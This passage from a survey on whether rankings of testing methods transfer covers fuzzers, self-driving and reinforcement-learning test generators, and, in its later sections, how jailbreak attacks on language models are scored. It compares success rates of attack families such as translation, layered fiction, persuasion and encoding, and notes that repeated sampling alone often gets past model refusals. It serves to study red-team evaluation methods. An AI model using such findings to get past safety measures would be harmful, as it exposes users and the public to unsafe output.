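The ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on one FuzzBench target barely predicts their ranking on another, partly because bugs are rare. Three of the 16 targets had only one known bug, and when fuzzers found the same average number of bugs, the researchers broke the tie at random. The weak agreement between rankings is therefore partly noise and can't be read as the size of the interaction between fuzzer and target.

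The coverage figures are better evidence that fuzzer rankings depend on the program. Böhme and colleagues compared coverage rankings from two separate sets of runs on the same programs, and these agreed very strongly. If chance changes the order so little on one program, most of the disagreement between programs must come from the programs themselves. An agreement of about 0.3 between programs means that fuzzers that do well on one tend to do well on the next, but with many exceptions.

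Averaging over eight or nine targets raises the agreement to about 0.8, because a fuzzer's good and bad matches with particular programs partly cancel out. The average order is therefore stable for programs like these, but it may not hold on any one of them. Someone choosing a fuzzer for a single program faces much more uncertainty than the 0.8 suggests.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a tester. On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the targets predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half much better than bug counts did (0.63 against 0.37). An indirect but precise score can transfer better than a direct score based on a few rare events. Coverage had almost no advantage on Magma, which has more bugs to find per program.

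### Program size and seeds

In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of a benchmark change the ranking of fuzzers, and compared the influence of these properties with that of the choice of fuzzer. They found that a fuzzer's rank depended substantially on both the programs and the seeds. With larger programs, or seeds that already covered more of the code, the widely used fuzzer AFL would rise in the ranking and LibFuzzer would fall.

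A ranking of fuzzers can depend on the seeds, or starting files, as well as on the program. Two teams could test the same fuzzers on the same program and reach different rankings because one team had collected better seeds. A ranking should therefore come with a description of the seeds used. Running time can also change the ranking. Böhme and colleagues found that rankings after one hour differed noticeably from those after 23 hours, while rankings after 12 hours were already very similar to the final ones.

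### Programs on which every method ties

Many programs can't be used to tell good testing methods from bad ones. Campos and colleagues left out trivial classes for this reason. Neelofar and colleagues found that all six of their generators did well on most of the Commons Collections classes, a kind of code that researchers often use as a benchmark. Almost any generator would look good if it were evaluated only on those classes.

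Very hard programs also cause ties. In the comparison by Campos and colleagues, no algorithm covered more than 25% of the branches in 28 classes. One of these classes needed a valid MP3 file, which EvoSuite could not produce, so the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Böhme and colleagues excluded seven of their 24 programs from the analysis because at most two of the ten fuzzers had found any bug in each.

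When two generators tie on most programs, their averages can hide large differences on the rest. Suppose they tie on 90 of 100 programs, A leads by 20 points on seven, and B leads by 20 points on three. A's average is only 0.8 points higher, even though the choice of generator changes the score by 20 points on ten programs. A tester who always uses A has a regret of 20 points on three of them.

An easy set of problems can also make a method look better than it is. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) discusses an award-winning study that used an evolutionary search to repair bugs without comparing it with random search. The evolutionary search began with 40 random candidates. In half of the cases, it needed on average at most 41 attempts to find a repair, so it had usually succeeded before any evolution began. Arcuri and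 Briand recommend always including random search in a comparison, because success on a problem that random search solves easily isn't evidence that a cleverer method is better.

Oliveira, Aleti and colleagues (2019), in *Footprints of Fitness Functions in Search-Based Software Testing*, created programs on which testing methods would perform differently. They had compared three ways of scoring tests on a standard collection of Java classes and found similar performance. This could mean that the three were essentially the same, that the classes were too uniform to separate them, or that the measured features missed what mattered. To get more varied classes, they used an evolutionary algorithm to generate small artificial ones on which one way of scoring would reach much higher coverage than another. Oltean had done something similar with mathematical functions, but Oliveira and colleagues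 discarded classes that did not resemble real code. Such classes can reveal weaknesses in a method that a standard benchmark misses, but finding out how often those weaknesses matter requires a sample of real programs.

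## Test methods for self-driving software and reinforcement-learning agents

A test of self-driving software is a whole simulated drive and can take minutes, so researchers rarely compare methods on more than a few systems. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) reports results for six test generators, each run against the same two driving agents. The generator that found by far the most failures in one agent found few in the other.

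### The same generators on two driving agents

Each generator had to design roads that would make a simulated car leave its lane. All the roads were flat and had two lanes, and the weather was always sunny. The organisers' software rejected any road that crossed itself, turned too sharply or left the map. Each generator had ten runs against each agent. Each run allowed one hour to generate roads and two hours of simulated driving.

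One agent was BeamNG.AI, which comes with the BeamNG.tech simulator. It receives the shape of the whole road in advance and plans a path that keeps the car close to the speed limit. The other was DAVE-2, a neural network that computes steering angles from camera images. Gambi and colleagues had trained it on images recorded while BeamNG.AI drove down the middle of the lane.

In *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) report how many failing tests their generator WOGAN and its closest rivals each found per run. The table lists these counts beside the organisers' measure of how varied the failures were.

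| Generator | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Variety, BeamNG.AI | Variety, DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN | 330.3 | 3.1 | 46% | 5% |
| AmbieGen | 90.4 | 15.3 | 58% | 23% |
| FreneticV | below 90.4 | 11.1 | 41% | 17% |

On BeamNG.AI, WOGAN found more than three times as many failures as AmbieGen, the next best method. On DAVE-2, AmbieGen found about five times as many as WOGAN. A tester who chose WOGAN for DAVE-2 based on its BeamNG.AI results would have had a regret of 12.2 failing tests per run. The difference on DAVE-2 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs was only 1.3 for WOGAN and 6.3 for AmbieGen.

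WOGAN spends the first fifth of its simulation time on random roads. It scores each road by the largest share of the car's body that leaves the lane during the drive. It then trains one neural network to generate roads like the highest-scoring ones, and another to predict a road's score without simulating it. From then on, it generates candidates, simulates the one with the highest predicted score and retrains both networks with the result.

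Peltomäki and colleagues think this score was not sensitive enough on DAVE-2. The car often stayed almost entirely inside its lane on random roads, so those roads scored close to zero and the networks had little to learn from. A search for unit tests has the same problem when a condition is either true or false. The developers now think they should have used the distance from the centre of the car to the edge of the lane, which varies even when the car stays inside it. They also developed WOGAN mainly on BeamNG.AI, so its settings may not have suited DAVE-2, much as settings tuned on some Java classes can do badly on others. Both explanations are plausible, but the developers did not report rerunning WOGAN with a different score or settings to test them.

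The agent, the speed limit and the failure threshold all changed between the two halves of the competition. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h, and a test counted as a failure if more than 85% of the car left the lane. DAVE-2 drove at up to 35 km/h, with a threshold of 10%. Gambi and colleagues lowered the threshold because it is harder to force a slow car off the road. The speed limit is part of the system's configuration, but the threshold is part of how failures are judged. The order did reverse between these two set-ups, but we can't tell from the results how much of the reversal was due to the agent, the speed or the threshold.

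The ranking by variety changed much less. Gambi and colleagues placed the failures on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, according to how many directions the road took and how much the steering varied. They calculated what share of the occupied cells each generator reached. AmbieGen came first on both agents, so a tester who chose the generator with the most variety on one agent would have had no regret on the other. Only two of the 15 pairs among the six generators changed order, which gives a tau of 0.73. Many of WOGAN's 330 failures on BeamNG.AI were alike, and its lead in number of failures disappears when similar failures count once.

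The official final scores agree even better, with a tau of 0.87, partly because variety made up only 60% of each score. The rest rewarded fast generation and a high share of valid roads, which hardly depend on the driving system being tested. On DAVE-2, a generator called EvoMBT had a variety score that rounds to zero, but it never produced an invalid road, so it scored 0.200 overall and beat another generator that scored 0.044. Testers who want to know which method finds failures should leave out the points for speed and validity before comparing rankings.

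*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the next year's competition, which used the same two agents and failure thresholds. Four of the six generators were improved versions of earlier entries. The table shows the average number of failures per run.

| Generator | BeamNG.AI | DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 |
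| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The top two generators and the last one kept their ranks, while the middle three reversed order, giving a tau of 0.6. The order of the middle three is uncertain because the counts on DAVE-2 are low and come from only five runs. But WOGAN did much worse on DAVE-2 for the second year in a row, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

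WOGAN still finished third overall because the final score added up the variety of failures on both agents, and WOGAN beat EvoMBT and RoadSign on one agent by more than it trailed them on the other. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the third place to WOGAN's results on DAVE-2. Their failure counts suggest that its better results were on BeamNG.AI, so the column headings in their final table are probably swapped.

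### When the first ranking was wrong

If a later study ranks the methods differently, different methods may work better on the new systems, or the first ranking may have been wrong. Repeating the comparison on the original system can distinguish these explanations. If the original order doesn't reappear there, the disagreement is not evidence that the ranking depends on the system.

A small error can produce a false difference in test results. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, give the example of ARIsTEO, a tool that searches for inputs on which a simulated control system violates a requirement. Its developers entered it in the same competition three years in a row, without changing the tool or the model. In 2020 they accidentally swapped two variables in one requirement, and ARIsTEO found a violation on the first simulation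 in all 50 runs. After they corrected the requirement and lengthened the simulation, it found none in 50 runs in 2021 and none in ten runs in 2022.

A larger case concerns MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022 as a way of testing agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A test consists of putting the agent in a starting situation and letting it act until it finishes or fails, for example by crashing. MDPFuzz works as follows:

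1. Run the agent from a set of random starting situations and store them in a pool with the reward from each run.
2. Change each stored situation slightly, run it again and record how much the reward changes. This is the situation's sensitivity.
3. Pick a situation from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, change it at random and run the agent from there.
4. If the agent fails, record the failure. If not, add the changed situation to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before, or if the run was unlike earlier ones.
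5. Repeat the last two steps until the budget runs out.

The last condition in step 4 is the coverage guidance, which was the main new feature of MDPFuzz. For a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the program calculates:

density = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The first term estimates how common the starting state is. Each fraction estimates, based on earlier runs, how common the next state is after the current one. These estimates come from two statistical models, which the program updates as it tests. The program counts a run as new if its density is below a threshold.

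Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with the same program without coverage guidance on four tasks and reported that MDPFuzz found more failures. Other researchers then used MDPFuzz as the baseline for their own methods. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found serious bugs in the original code.

In a task where several agents navigate together, the program stored a link to each starting situation instead of a copy. The stored situations therefore changed as the simulation ran, and the pool filled with situations in which the task was already over. The program also failed to use the slightly altered situations when it measured sensitivity. In another task, with a two-legged walking robot, about one in five mutations changed nothing. The code contained the plain fuzzer for only one of the four tasks, and that version still spent time calculating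 coverage it didn't use. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that this unused calculation slowed down the plain fuzzer on every task in the original comparison.

They corrected the bugs and gave both methods equal time. They then rewrote both programs from the published description, added random testing and three new tasks, and gave every method 5,000 tests.

| Task | Corrected original code, equal time | Rewritten code, equal number of tests |
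|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Plain fuzzer first | Plain fuzzer first, random testing last |
| Two-legged walking | Plain fuzzer first | Fuzzers close, random testing last |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | MDPFuzz first | Plain fuzzer first, random testing last |
| Cooperative navigation | Plain fuzzer first | Fuzzers close, random testing last |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Not included | Fuzzers close, random testing last |
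| Driving a taxi on a grid | Not included | Fuzzers close, random testing last |
| Landing a spacecraft | Not included | Three-way tie |

MDPFuzz won that task, as in the original paper, when the navigation bugs were only partly fixed, but it lost when all of them were fixed. This suggests that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

Giving each method the same number of tests favours MDPFuzz, because calculating coverage more than doubled its running time on every task except CARLA. Even so, in the rewritten version it never found more failures than the plain fuzzer, which found 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more on CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage models and found no clear best one, so badly chosen settings don't explain the result.

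CARLA is the only task on which the corrected and rewritten programs produce different winners. Both tested the same driving agent, so a difference between systems can't explain this. Possible causes are the original program's several departures from the published method, some randomness in CARLA that the researchers could not control, and having only three runs per method.

The fuzzers did no better than random testing on the spacecraft task, and this three-way tie surprised the researchers. The agent failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations. They tried four million starting situations and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions of the input space, which should have helped a fuzzer that works by changing earlier tests.

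In the rewritten version, the plain fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks, and both beat random testing on six. Apart from ties, that order transferred across quite different agents. The published order of MDPFuzz and the plain fuzzer was wrong even for the tasks it came from. Someone comparing the published ranking with a correct one from a new task would have seen a reversal and might have attributed it to the change of task.

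### A reinforcement-learning tester against random testing

Reinforcement learning can also generate the tests. In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand introduced MORLOT, which controls a simulated pedestrian, the weather and the vehicle in front of a self-driving car, and learns to make the car violate six requirements, such as not hitting the pedestrian. They reported that it beat random testing and existing search methods in tests of TransFuser, then the highest-ranked driving system on CARLA's public leaderboard.

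In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison of MORLOT with random testing on the same driving system and the same three routes. They found a setting in the code that changed how it detected collisions. With the default setting, the code judged random testing only by the distance between objects. This distance often stayed slightly above zero even when the simulator's sensors had registered a crash, so the crash didn't count. MORLOT's code counted these crashes because it overrode the distance whenever a sensor registered one.

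The table shows the average number of violations per run, over 20 runs of four hours each.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, distance only | Random testing, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the default setting, Giamattei and colleagues reproduced the original result that MORLOT outperformed random testing. When they turned on the sensors for random testing, MORLOT's advantage disappeared on every route, and the remaining differences in how many violated requirements the two methods found were not statistically significant.

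They also found why MORLOT had learned so little. It kept a table of which actions had worked in which states, but described each state with 19 values, most continuous, such as exact positions and speeds. The same state hardly ever recurred, so MORLOT could rarely use what it had stored. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit objects such as traffic signs, which never happened in any run.

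Giamattei and colleagues then switched to a deep Q-network (DQN) with a single goal, making the car collide with the vehicle in front. A DQN uses a neural network instead of a table, so it can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route.

The researchers traced this reversal to the layout of the routes and the DQN agent's reward. The agent got a small reward at every step for keeping the two vehicles close together, and a very large one for a collision. It learned to steer the front vehicle to one side. On the straight and right-turn routes, the front vehicle then hit roadside obstacles and partly blocked the lane, and the tested car ran into it. On the left-turn route, an obstacle stands straight ahead of the starting point. Random steering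 commands mostly cancelled out, so the front vehicle went straight, hit the obstacle and blocked the lane. The DQN agent steered away from the obstacle and collected the small rewards for staying close.

If each route counts as a separate system under test, this is a real interaction. All the methods had the same judge and the same budget, and the difference in the number of collisions is significant in both directions. On a second measure, which also counts how early the collisions came, DQN's advantage on the straight route was not significant. The driving software and the simulator were the same on all three routes, so even a small change to the system can reverse a ranking.

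### Rankings that held in new conditions

Nejati and colleagues repeated one of their group's earlier comparisons on a different driving system. They compared NSGAII, an older and widely used evolutionary search that pursues several goals at once, with NSGAII-DT, which adds decision trees. The trees learn from the tests run so far which combinations of inputs tend to cause failures, and NSGAII-DT then concentrates its search on those combinations. The original study tested an automatic emergency brake with a pedestrian crossing a street. The replication tested an automated parking system with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Both studies used the same simulator and gave each method enough time for at least 1,000 simulations.

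| System | NSGAII | NSGAII-DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 411 | 731 | 1.8 |
| Automated parking | 639 | 1,733 | 2.7 |

NSGAII-DT found more distinct failures than the other method on both systems. In the original study, its solutions were also spread much better across the trade-offs between goals, but this advantage did not carry over to the parking system, where the two methods were almost the same.

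The definition of "distinct" weakens the result, because two failures counted as distinct if any input value differed, however slightly. Nejati and colleagues note that moving a pedestrian a little to one side may produce essentially the same failure. Such a loose definition probably favors a method that concentrates on places where it has already found failures. In the 2022 competition, WOGAN lost its lead on BeamNG.AI when similar failures counted only once, and the same could happen here.

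*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) tested a related task on a much larger scale. Given 36 existing collections of simulated drives, five tools and a random selector had to choose the drives in which the car would fail. The collections differed in the road generator and in conditions such as the driving agent's settings. On average, the car failed in 80% of the drives chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, compared with 38% of those chosen at random.

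Birchler and colleagues report only averages and extremes, so tau between collections can't be calculated. But the extremes show that ITS4SDC beat both random selection and a tool called Graph Selector on all 36 collections. In ITS4SDC's worst collection, 69.1% of the drives it chose were failures, while the best results were 56.1% for random selection and 68.4% for Graph Selector. This is strong evidence of a stable ranking, but under favourable conditions. Each tool first received 80% of the drives from a collection, with their results, and then chose from the remaining 20%. The tools could therefore adapt to every collection before the test, which a tester with a completely new system can't count on.

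### Changes in the simulator and the autopilot

The simulator can also affect the results, even when the driving software is the same. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system with the same search method in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scenes were nearly identical, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it. The search produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 from PreScan and 236 from Pro-SiVIC, so the method appeared to work equally well in both.

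The individual tests transferred much less evenly. Only 34.1% of the 229 failures from PreScan were still failures in Pro-SiVIC, while 89.8% of the failures from Pro-SiVIC were still failures in PreScan. The same kind of asymmetry appeared when the organisers of the prompt-injection competition reran attacks on other language models. Borg and colleagues used only one search method, so their study does not show whether a ranking of methods would stay the same in a different simulator.

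The study does suggest how a ranking could change. The search used three scores to judge how close a test came to a failure. The distance from the pedestrian to the system's warning area was the most consistent between simulators, and the estimated time to a collision was the least consistent. When the researchers reran the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the estimated time differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of them. Two methods that rely on different scores could therefore change places when the simulator changes, because the score guiding one of them would be very different.

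Differences between autopilots may also affect how test methods rank. Many methods assume that a car that passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones. They may also assume that a car that can complete a manoeuvre from its starting point can complete it from any point along the way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that most did not behave this consistently. A method that looks for the hardest test an autopilot can pass, and treats everything easier as safe, would miss an inconsistent autopilot's failures on easier tests. Random testing doesn't depend on this assumption, so it might do relatively better on such autopilots. Li and colleagues did not rank methods on the eight autopilots, so this prediction still needs testing.

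## How judges, attempt budgets and settings change a ranking

MORLOT lost its lead over random testing once the researchers counted crashes the same way for both methods. Two jailbreak attacks can also swap ranks on a single unchanged model when the judge, the number of attempts or the attacks' settings change. If two studies test different models and also differ in one of these, the models may not be the reason their rankings disagree.

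### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, the chance that an attack achieves a harmful goal. This probability depends on:

- the goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is;
- the success criterion, meaning what a response must contain to count as harmful;
- the conditions, meaning what the attacker knows and may change, how many attempts are allowed, and how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict.

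A study's list of test requests stands in for the goals, and its judge stands in for the criterion. Two ASRs are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. Comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under an old one, for example, fails the first requirement, and a larger trial wouldn't fix that.

### One attempt against the best of 392

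Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison with unequal numbers of attempts in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Huang's attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses for their own attack, eight at each of 49 settings, and judged the one that a scoring model rated highest. They judged a single response for the older attack.

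If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so the request will almost certainly count as broken. The two percentages therefore don't show which attack is better. The older attack tries 500 strings as it runs, and judging 392 of them would have been a fairer comparison.

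Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the same model, the success rate of a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but reduced the number with no chance of success. Most of the attack's apparent strength came from sampling many responses rather than from finding a setting that made the model less safe.

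Repeating an unmodified request is a surprisingly strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of 17 attacks, sent each one unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of those attacks had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

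Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. Any method, including simply repeating the request, can succeed on harmless requests, so these requests bring all the scores closer together and hide differences between attacks.

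Nguyen and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B at an ordinary temperature. When they sampled one response to each of 50 unmodified requests, none of their three judges found a success. When they sampled 100 responses per request, the language-model judge, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, counted 50% of the requests as broken. None of their eight attacks, which had smaller budgets, scored above 30% with the same judge.

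### Why the order changes with the number of attempts

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but the winner can still depend on that number. Suppose attack P works 90% of the time on half of the requests and never on the others, while attack Q works 30% of the time on every request. With one attempt per request, P is expected to succeed on 45% of requests and Q on 30%. If each request gets two independent attempts, Q moves ahead, with 51% to P's 49.5%.

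| Attack | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 50% | 36% |
| Q | 30% | 97% | 3% |

P is better with one attempt, but Q is far better with ten. The last column uses the rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. This measures how dependable an attack is, and the score falls as attempts increase.

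Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−b)

C and b are constant for a given combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. If many requests have almost no chance of success, b is small and the ASR rises slowly. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50% of requests within ten attempts, with b = 0.2, while another succeeds on 40%, with b = 0.5. After 100 attempts, the formula gives 68% for the first attack and 81% for the second.

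Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text was behind a rival after one attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points. A tester may therefore be able to predict a change in ranking without running every attempt.

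*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal in ranking, using the same model (Llama 3.1 8B), judge and 200 requests. After five calls to the model, a tree search had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random text changes on 43.5%. After 100 calls, random changes led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The later lead is less certain because it is only nine requests, compared with 34 for the earlier one.

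He and colleagues measure budgets in calls to the target model because every attack makes such calls, providers limit them, and testers can count them even on a closed model. But attacks that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation, since the tree search also runs a second language model to write its prompts and the random changes don't. A lab testing its own model has no provider limiting its calls, so it may care more about total computation.

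Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna when they changed the protocol for the layered-fiction attack and for one that repeatedly rewrites the request. The language-model judge gave these results:

| Protocol | Layered fiction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32%, with one response | 64%, with up to 25 responses |
| Revised | 66%, with five responses | 16%, with up to five responses |

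Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. Besides the change in budget, rewriting went from five separate searches to one, losing four starting points. The experiment can't separate these effects, and the researchers did not repeat it to measure chance variation. If the fiction attack had a 32% chance on every request, five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 85% of requests. The actual figure of 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others, as in the formula of Feng and colleagues.

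### How judge errors can reverse an order

Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. A response can count as a success because it is one and the judge recognises it, which has probability TPR × α. It can also count because it is a failure and the judge makes a mistake, which has probability FPR × (1 − α). With one response per request, the expected ASR is therefore:

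E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has the same error rates on attacks A and B, their expected ASRs differ by (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B), where α is an attack's true success rate. A judge better than chance has a TPR above its FPR, so its errors shrink the expected gap between the attacks but don't change their order.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 50% of requests and attack B on 40%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes for both. If it also labels 5% of A's failures as successes, but 40% of B's, the expected measured ASRs are 47.5% for A and 60% for B.

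A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make an attack look more successful on one than on the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each model and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on one model but 90% and 30% on the other, the expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

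Judge errors can make a ranking look either less or more transferable than it is. If a judge overrates an attack only on some models, the ranking will appear to change between models. If it overrates the attack on every model, the same wrong ranking will appear on all of them and seem to transfer well.

These errors also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 independent attempts, even if no response was harmful. Larger budgets therefore raise false successes along with real ones. This is another reason to doubt the lead that random text changes took late in the comparison by He and colleagues. Their judge was a guard classifier, a model trained to flag unsafe text. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that another guard classifier inflated success rates compared with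 a judge that checked whether the request had been fulfilled, when both scored the same stored responses.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored all eight of their attacks in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The rubric judge is the language model, which gives refusals a score of zero. These are the averages over three models:

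| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised character string | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
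| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. On Vicuna alone, it ties for first with 100% under keyword matching and comes last with 6% under the rubric judge. Tau is −0.46 between the keyword and rubric columns, compared with about −0.2 between Llama 2 and Vicuna under the rubric judge, so changing the judge reordered these attacks more than switching between those two models did.

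Keyword matching was clearly wrong about many of the translation results. The researchers read one final Vicuna response for each of the 50 requests, and 31 of the responses only translated the request back into English. Those 31 contained no refusal, but they didn't answer the request either.

This doesn't prove that the rubric judge's order is correct. Nobody checked its verdicts systematically against human labels, and the language model behind it also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which the judge ranked first. Strictness alone can't explain the disagreements, because the classifier scores translation much higher than the rubric judge does but layered fiction much lower. The three procedures also differ in how they choose among several responses to the same request, so the columns compare whole scoring procedures rather than judges alone.

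Keyword matching matters for older rankings because it was common. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that keyword matching made up 23.1% of the evaluation methods in use. Researchers had their own lists of refusal phrases, so two studies that both used keyword matching could count the same response differently.

### How accurate the judges are

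*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attacks (counting plain requests as one). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to chance. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, correctly labeled 45% of the responses to plain requests from Llama 3.1 8B, but 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

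These errors changed which attack came first on Gemma-3-1B. An attack that randomly changes the text over many attempts had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of apparent successes that people confirmed. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so this correction removes false successes but can't add real ones that the judge missed.

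The same selection makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary output, because it leaves out the obvious refusals. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two other sets of human-labelled responses, only one of which included refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the set with refusals. JADES, the best judge, agreed with them on 92.3% of that set, which its own developers had created, and on 95.2% of the set without refusals. Refusals therefore don't explain the whole difference between the two studies, which also covered different models and attacks.

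Even a good judge can overstate an attack's success when the attack gets many attempts. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on the first set. If its errors were independent, ten failed attempts per request would produce at least one false success on about 45% of requests.

Some researchers use several judges to reduce such errors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges, each from a different model family, agree that the response is harmful. It also checks whether the ranking of the tested models changes as the required number of votes varies from one to five. This check guards against a badly chosen threshold, but not against errors the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were almost unanimous on several kinds of request but still disagreed with the human labels.

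The red-team study argues that using the same panel of judges for every model preserves the gaps between models. However, the formula for expected ASR shows that those gaps can change if the panel's error rates differ between models. Testers can check for such differences by having people label a sample of responses from each attack-model pair, including some that the judges rejected.

### One attack with many settings

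An attack's score also depends on its settings, such as which instructions it gives to the model that writes its prompts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report results for every setting they try. They propose two summaries:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = share of requests broken by at least one setting

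Two families of attacks ran against Mistral-7B with the same judge and the same 100 requests. One refines its prompts over several rounds, and the other teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code.

| Measure | Refinement, 9 settings | Encoding, 36 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Best ASR | 69% | 81% |
| Mean ASR | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| Variant sensitivity | 0.425 | 0.803 |
| Union coverage | 88% | 100% |

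Refinement has the better average score, but the encoding attack has the better top score, so a paper that reported only the best setting for each would rank encoding first.

The mean depends on which settings the researchers include, so it isn't a neutral alternative. The six highest-scoring settings of the encoding attack averaged 66%, and the other 30 averaged 6%. As Maple and colleagues define them, those six settings leave every letter unchanged. The headline score of 81% is therefore weak evidence that encoding helps on this model.

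Union coverage has the same problem as taking the best of 392 responses. The encoding attack had 36 tries at each request, while refinement had nine runs of up to three rounds. Some of the gain from trying many settings may come from asking more often. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much the variety of settings adds.

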